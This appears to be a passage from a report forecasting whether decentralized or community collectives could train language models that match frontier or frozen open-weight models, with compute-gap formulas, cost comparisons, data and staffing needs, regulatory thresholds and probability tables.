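Nobody has shown that a language model would attract that many people. Folding@home grew quickly in early 2020 because people wanted to help with Covid-19 research, and they could join with almost any computer. Pluralis received requests from 612 internet addresses, and a collective would need hundreds of times as many contributors.

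The second precedent was Bitcoin, whose miners own equipment worth about $30 billion. Epoch AI got this figure by multiplying the network's speed, about 943 exahashes per second, by a mining company's cost of $30 million per exahash. Bitcoin's chips can't train a language model, so Bitcoin is a precedent only for how much investment a token can attract. At the price of Anthropic's site, $30 billion would buy the equivalent of about 600,000 H100s, enough for a 100-day run of about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, twice GPT-6 Astra's total.

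But Bitcoin miners buy equipment because the network pays them in a currency people already want. A training network's token has to hold its value before the model is finished, and Covenant AI's split from Bittensor showed how quickly investors can leave. Bitcoin's scale is better seen as an upper limit than as something a collective can plan for.

The third precedent was the world's stock of AI chips, equivalent to about 15.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of it and that the top developers together probably used under half. But five large cloud and technology companies own about 71 percent of the total, and their share is rising. If a collective could borrow 1 percent of what everyone else owns, it would have the equivalent of about 45,000 H100s, which could do 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days.

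From these precedents, Epoch AI concluded that internet runs could become 50 to 5,000 times larger and that their rapid growth could last another three to six years. The second conclusion seems to rest on the wrong growth rate. At twentyfold a year, runs would become 50 times larger in 1.3 years and 5,000 times larger in 2.8. They would take three to six years at fourfold a year, the rate at which collectives were gaining on companies. If growth returned to twentyfold a year, runs would reach these limits before 2030.

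### Catching up with the frontier

Suppose a collective's largest run grows by a factor *c* each year and the largest company run by a factor *f*. After *t* years, the collective has gained on the company by (*c* ÷ *f*)ᵗ. It catches up when this equals the starting gap, so:

years to catch up = ln(gap) ÷ ln(*c* ÷ *f*)

where ln is the natural logarithm. With today's gap of 2,100 and frontier growth of fivefold a year:

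| Yearly growth of the collective's runs | Years to catch up |
|---|---|
| 20× | 5.5 |
| 10× | 11 |
| 5× | never |
| 3× | never, and the gap grows 1.7-fold a year |

If the collective's training compute grew fivefold a year, the same rate as the frontier's, it would stay 2,100 times smaller. If it grew twentyfold a year, it would catch up in mid-2032, about a year later than Epoch AI's calculation implied. Catching up at that rate would take 6.8 years if training across thousands of sites also needed six times as much compute for the same quality.

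Even the 5.5-year case is hard to believe. By then both sides would be using about 7 × 10³⁰ FLOP per run, or 100 days on two billion H100s. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the AI computing capacity added each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If the world's total stock grew that fast too, a single run would occupy about a third of it. Volunteers wouldn't assemble that large a share, though a few large companies conceivably might.

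The companies' compute growth may slow. Epoch AI finds that longer training runs account for about a third of the growth in frontier compute since 2018, and that this source of growth may run out around 2027. Without it, frontier training compute would grow about 2.9-fold a year. A collective whose compute kept growing fivefold a year would then catch up in 14 years. Capability growth shows no sign of slowing yet. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on Epoch AI's capability index in November 2026, about six points above the earlier trend of 14 points a year.

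### Catching up with a frozen model

A model whose developer has stopped updating it is much easier to catch. The collective's runs get larger each year, and better methods reduce the compute needed to match the model. If that requirement falls by a factor *e* each year:

years to catch up = ln(gap) ÷ ln(*c* × *e*)

The gap is harder to estimate because capability depends on methods as well as compute, but there are two rough ways to do it for Kimi K3.

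One way to estimate the gap is to start from compute. Epoch AI estimates that the earlier Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A guess for Kimi K3, a later and very large model, is 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 100 times Covenant-72B's total. The collective's methods would also be worse than Moonshot's. Marin's open recipe is nine to fifteen months behind the best open-weight models of similar size, which is equivalent to using about six times less compute if efficiency improves sixfold a year. Multiplying the two factors gives a gap of about 600 times in effective compute.

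The other method starts from benchmark scores. Covenant-72B is about 43 points behind Kimi K3 on Epoch AI's index, which is about 3.07 years of progress at the frontier. If compute grew fivefold and efficiency sixfold in each of those years, the gap in effective compute would be about 30^3.07, or 34,000 times. This estimate is probably too high, since a new collective could start with Marin's recipe instead of Covenant-72B's.

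| Starting gap | Yearly efficiency gain | Years at 5× growth | Years at 20× growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 6× | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| 600 | 2× | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| 600 | none | 4.0 | 2.1 |
| 34,000 | 6× | 3.1 | 2.2 |
| 34,000 | 2× | 4.5 | 2.8 |
| 34,000 | none | 6.5 | 3.5 |

A collective could plausibly match Kimi K3 in its current form within two to five years, even if its runs grow only fivefold a year. If runs grow threefold and efficiency doubles each year, the larger gap would take 5.8 years to close.

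The formula does not show how much hardware this growth would require. Growing fivefold a year for three years would take a collective from 4.8 × 10²³ to 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A run of that size would need about 14,000 chips as fast as Marin's for 100 days, while Covenant-72B used fewer than 200 GPUs on average.

### Whether better methods would still reach collectives

Efficiency gains cancel out in the first formula only if companies and collectives get the same gains. Suppose companies stopped publishing and their methods kept becoming six times as efficient each year, while public methods became only 1.5 times as efficient. A collective whose compute grew twentyfold a year would then improve 20 × 1.5 = 30 times a year, and a company whose compute grew fivefold would improve 5 × 6 = 30 times. The collective would never catch up, even at Epoch AI's high growth rate.

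Private methods can make a large difference to how much compute pretraining takes. *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), from the startup Magic, describes a base model that matches DeepSeek V4 Pro's base model with about one-fiftieth of the compute. The run used roughly half as much compute as GPT-3 and about a third as much as Covenant-72B, and it cost about $500,000. Magic then trained a model with ten times as much compute, for about $4 million, and it predicted text better than any open base model available for testing.

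The comparison covers how well the models predict text they haven't seen, such as private code and recent research papers, but not how well they would do as assistants. The saving varied by subject, from about 21-fold on mathematics papers to 127-fold on step-by-step solutions to math problems. Magic deliberately gives less priority to subjects such as local news, which a tenants' union might need more than code.

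If a collective had Magic's recipe, it could probably pretrain a base model close to the best open ones with no more machines than were used to train Covenant-72B. Magic attributes its gains to tens of separate changes to the model's architecture, optimizer, training objective and data. A collective that knew only those four categories would still have to find the changes itself. It would also have to test them on models large enough to show which ones keep working, because Magic found that many ideas that improved tiny models didn't help big ones.

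Collectives would still get some improvements after a release stop. Universities and groups such as Ai2 and Marin publish their methods, and researchers who change jobs take ideas with them. AI agents can also search for improvements. A reasonable guess is that public methods would improve two- or threefold a year rather than sixfold, but little evidence supports it.

A collective can also save compute by training for a narrow purpose. *SWE-PreTrain* (Chai, 2026) trained small models only on records of AI agents doing programming work, with no general web text. A model with 905 million parameters solved 34 of 91 real software problems, and one with 22.8 million solved three. These results are impressive for models that fit easily on a phone, but a model trained only on programming records can't help people with everyday questions, such as those about rent. The records also came from agents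 built on other language models, so a collective that copied the method would give up the third degree of independence.

### What else a collective has to pay for

A collective that wants a strong reasoning model should expect post-training to take roughly as much compute as pretraining. INTELLECT-3's post-training took about 750,000 GPU-hours (512 GPUs for two months), while Covenant-72B's pretraining took about 420,000 on faster chips.

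A group with its own values would also need problems and graders for RL, and would have to write many of them itself. RL on scattered machines has not yet produced large gains. Kryś and colleagues cite later tests in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than the model it started from, though it's unclear whether training on scattered machines contributed to this.

Data is less of an obstacle than it used to be. *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) describes how Marin's team assembled 152 open datasets with 25.25 trillion tokens, about 23 times as much text as Covenant-72B used. The team removed duplicates and test answers, sorted the rest into 200 groups by topic and quality, and ran just over 1,000 small training experiments to decide how often the model should see each group. The code is public, so a collective could reuse it.

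Marin's team ran experiments to predict which data mix would do best on benchmarks, and chose that one. A collective could run the same experiments to optimize for something else, such as how well a model understands its members' dialect, if it could measure that. It would still rely on a handful of open-source labs for most of the text.

Once a model is trained, somebody has to pay to run it, and a large model needs data-center hardware that most community groups can't afford to keep in use. Epoch AI finds that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that prices are dropping faster than for any earlier transformative technology. Lower running costs help a collective serve its members, but they also make closed models cheaper, so members have less reason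 to wait for their own.

#### Skilled staff

Marin needed ten full-time employees for its largest run. AI agents may now be reducing the number of people needed to train a model. 凤凰网's *什么？一个人就能训练大模型，指标还能硬刚K3V4？* (2026) describes a coding model with between 100 and 500 billion parameters from the startup Mirendil. One researcher built it in three and a half months for under $10 million. The researcher decided what to try and which results to trust, while AI agents wrote more than 99 percent of the code, ran the experiments and diagnosed errors.

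Mirendil used only public data and says it used no distillation or synthetic text. Its model predicted new code better than GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4 but worse than Kimi K3, with a loss of 0.222 compared with Kimi K3's 0.193. Kimi K3's real lead is probably larger, because it had been post-trained and Mirendil's model had not, and post-training usually makes a model worse at plain prediction.

This is good evidence that a small team can now do the engineering for a large pretraining run, but weaker evidence that a volunteer group could. The researcher worked at Mirendil, which had about 20 experienced staff from leading AI labs and $200 million in funding. It has since raised another $1 billion, according to Webrazzi's *Yapay zeka modelleri ve ajan yazılımları geliştiren Mirendil, 1 milyar dolar yatırım* (2026). As 凤凰网 points out, $10 million is still far more than most individuals and small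 teams can afford. The costs 凤凰网 lists are agents' tokens, data processing and research experiments, so the final training run may cost extra.

Researchers are also testing whether agents can do post-training. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent 10 hours on one H100 to turn a base model into a useful assistant. The GPU time for such an attempt costs about as much as a restaurant meal, so a collective could let an agent make many attempts and keep the best.

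If a collective uses a company's AI agent to design data filters and write example conversations, that company's idea of a good answer can enter the model. To limit this, the collective could let agents handle the code and leave decisions about data and graders to its members. It would also have to check that the developer's terms allow customers to use the agent to build a competing model.

### Pooling machines, renting them or being given them

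A collective with money could rent GPUs in one place instead of connecting machines over the internet. Working alone, Vergnes trained a small model for 43 hours on eight rented B200s (*Training a 3.8B LLM to 0.384 CORE for $998*, 2026). This cost about $2.90 per GPU-hour, less than half the price Cruz gives for Covenant-72B's contributors.

| Run | GPU-hours | Cost at $2.90 per hour | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
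| Vergnes's 3.8B model | 344 | $998 | 1.5 × 10²¹ |
| Covenant-72B, over the internet | about 420,000 | about $1.2 million | 4.8 × 10²³ |
| Marin 535B, on one donated cluster | about 1.4 million | about $4.1 million | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

If each of Marin's chips counts as one B200, Marin's run took 3.4 times as many GPU-hours as Covenant-72B's but did 5.2 times as much computing, so each dollar would have bought about 1.6 times as much. Much of the difference comes from the roughly three in ten updates that Gauntlet didn't use. Marin's model probably also got more capability from each operation.

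So a group that would have to pay market prices for its GPUs should usually rent a cluster. A run of 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the same hourly price would cost about $100 million at Marin's efficiency and over $150 million at Covenant-72B's. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* puts the most expensive training runs at hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times what GPT-4 cost.

Pooling hardware makes financial sense when members already own GPUs that would otherwise sit idle, because they pay for little more than electricity. It can also raise money that a collective couldn't raise otherwise, as Bittensor did with its tokens. No single cloud provider or donor can end the run. That could matter if government pressure had led companies to stop releasing weights, since cloud providers might then refuse to rent a large cluster to a group planning to publish a similar model.

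A collective could combine these options by renting a cluster for pretraining, where fast connections save the most, and asking members to generate answers for RL on their own machines. This would probably produce a better model for the same money than doing everything over the internet.

### How rules for large training runs could affect collectives

Some laws place extra duties on developers whose training runs exceed a compute threshold. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Covenant-72B used about a twentieth of that. If compute grew fivefold a year, training runs over the internet would pass the threshold in early 2028, about a year before reaching the 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in the example above.

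A law like this needs someone to hold responsible. Kryś and colleagues distinguish distributed training, in which one organization coordinates several sites, from decentralized training, in which a community supplies the machines and nobody coordinates them. They acknowledge that no project had fully achieved decentralized training. Every large training run over the internet so far has had an organizer, and a regulator could assign the legal duties to that organizer.

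Governments can probably still see who has enough chips for a frontier run. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz say that only around a dozen companies own data centers capable of such a run, even if it is split across several locations. Companies that rent out computing power also know who their large customers are. The article adds that seeing who has enough chips could become harder if developers shift more training to reinforcement learning, which needs less communication between machines.

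The main argument for covering collectives is about control. If a model turns out to be dangerous, a government can order a company to shut it down, but a network with no owner might have nobody to receive the order. Kryś and colleagues raise this "no off-switch" problem and say that people who build decentralized AI recognize it too but have no clear solution. Exempting collectives would also be unfair to companies that trained equally capable models.

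But rules written for large companies could stop small groups from training at all, because a safety evaluation costs about as much for a parish as for OpenAI. That would leave more power with the few companies that can afford to comply. Collectives may also be able to do things that companies can't, such as training on private records that never leave their owners' machines. Kryś and colleagues suggest judging decentralized training by its marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds to what already exists. They think governments may not need to intervene if decentralized training stays far behind the frontier and defenses keep improving.

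By that standard, collectives currently add very little risk, because anyone can download a much stronger model than any collective has trained. If open-weight releases stopped, this would remain true as long as people kept copies of Kimi K3. But if a collective trained a model much stronger than any with public weights, it would be hard to argue that the collective should face fewer safety tests than a company.

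Compute is also becoming a worse measure of danger. If Magic can match a leading open base model with a fiftieth of the compute, a fixed compute threshold will miss capable models. backslashN raises the same concern about international agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters, given how little compute most Claude models took. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* attributes the disclosure about Claude's training compute to Anthropic's chief science officer. Rules based on tests of what a finished model can do would be fairer, and would spare collectives whose models are large but harmless. But those tests come too late if the danger arises during training or if the organizer publishes the weights before anyone tests them.

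If companies stopped releasing model weights for commercial reasons, a collective could still publish whatever it managed to train. But if governments had banned the release of weights above a certain capability, the ban would presumably cover collectives too, and one that reached that level might be unable to share its model even with its own members.

### Forecasts

These estimates are judgments informed by the formulas. They assume that all developers stop releasing near-frontier weights at the start of 2027, that existing weights remain available, and that no law forbids a collective from training. The last column covers any collective that trains on one large cluster, whether rented or provided by a donor or government.

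| What the collective's own base model achieves after post-training | Over the internet | On one cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the best closed model of the time, by the end of 2030 | 1% | 3% |
| Matches Kimi K3, by the end of 2029 | 25% | 55% |
| Matches Kimi K3, by the end of 2031 | 40% | 75% |
| Good enough for simple community uses, by the end of 2028 | 85% | 95% |

Collectives are very unlikely to match the best closed models, because for years they would have to grow several times faster than the companies building those models, with worse access to new methods. Most of the small chance that they succeed comes from cases where the companies stop, for example because governments agree to a long pause that exempts smaller training runs.

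The forecasts for matching Kimi K3 are lower than the second formula alone implies. That formula gives two to five years for fivefold growth, but nobody has finished an internet run larger than Covenant-72B since March 2026, and nobody has promised the roughly $100 million that three more years of such growth could require. Training on a cluster has better odds because Marin has already trained at five times Covenant-72B's scale and Apertus at thirteen times, and public bodies own machines that could do more. Paid programming may require somewhat less than Kimi K3's level, so the chance of a useful coding model is perhaps ten percentage points higher.

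Simple community uses include answering members' routine questions, summarizing documents and translating between languages the model knows. Covenant-72B could probably do some of this already, and better public data and post-training should be enough for much of the rest. The main risk is that members get used to closed models and stop being satisfied with simple help.

The estimated chance of matching Kimi K3 over the internet by 2029 is 25 percent, but it would change with new evidence. If compute grows fivefold a year from Covenant-72B, an internet run should reach about 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the end of 2027. If one does, 40 percent would be more reasonable. If none has passed 10²⁴ FLOP by then, the estimate should fall to about 10 percent. The publication of a training recipe as efficient as Magic's would matter even more. It would raise the chance above half, because a collective could then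 come close to the best open base models with as many machines as collectives have already shown they can gather.
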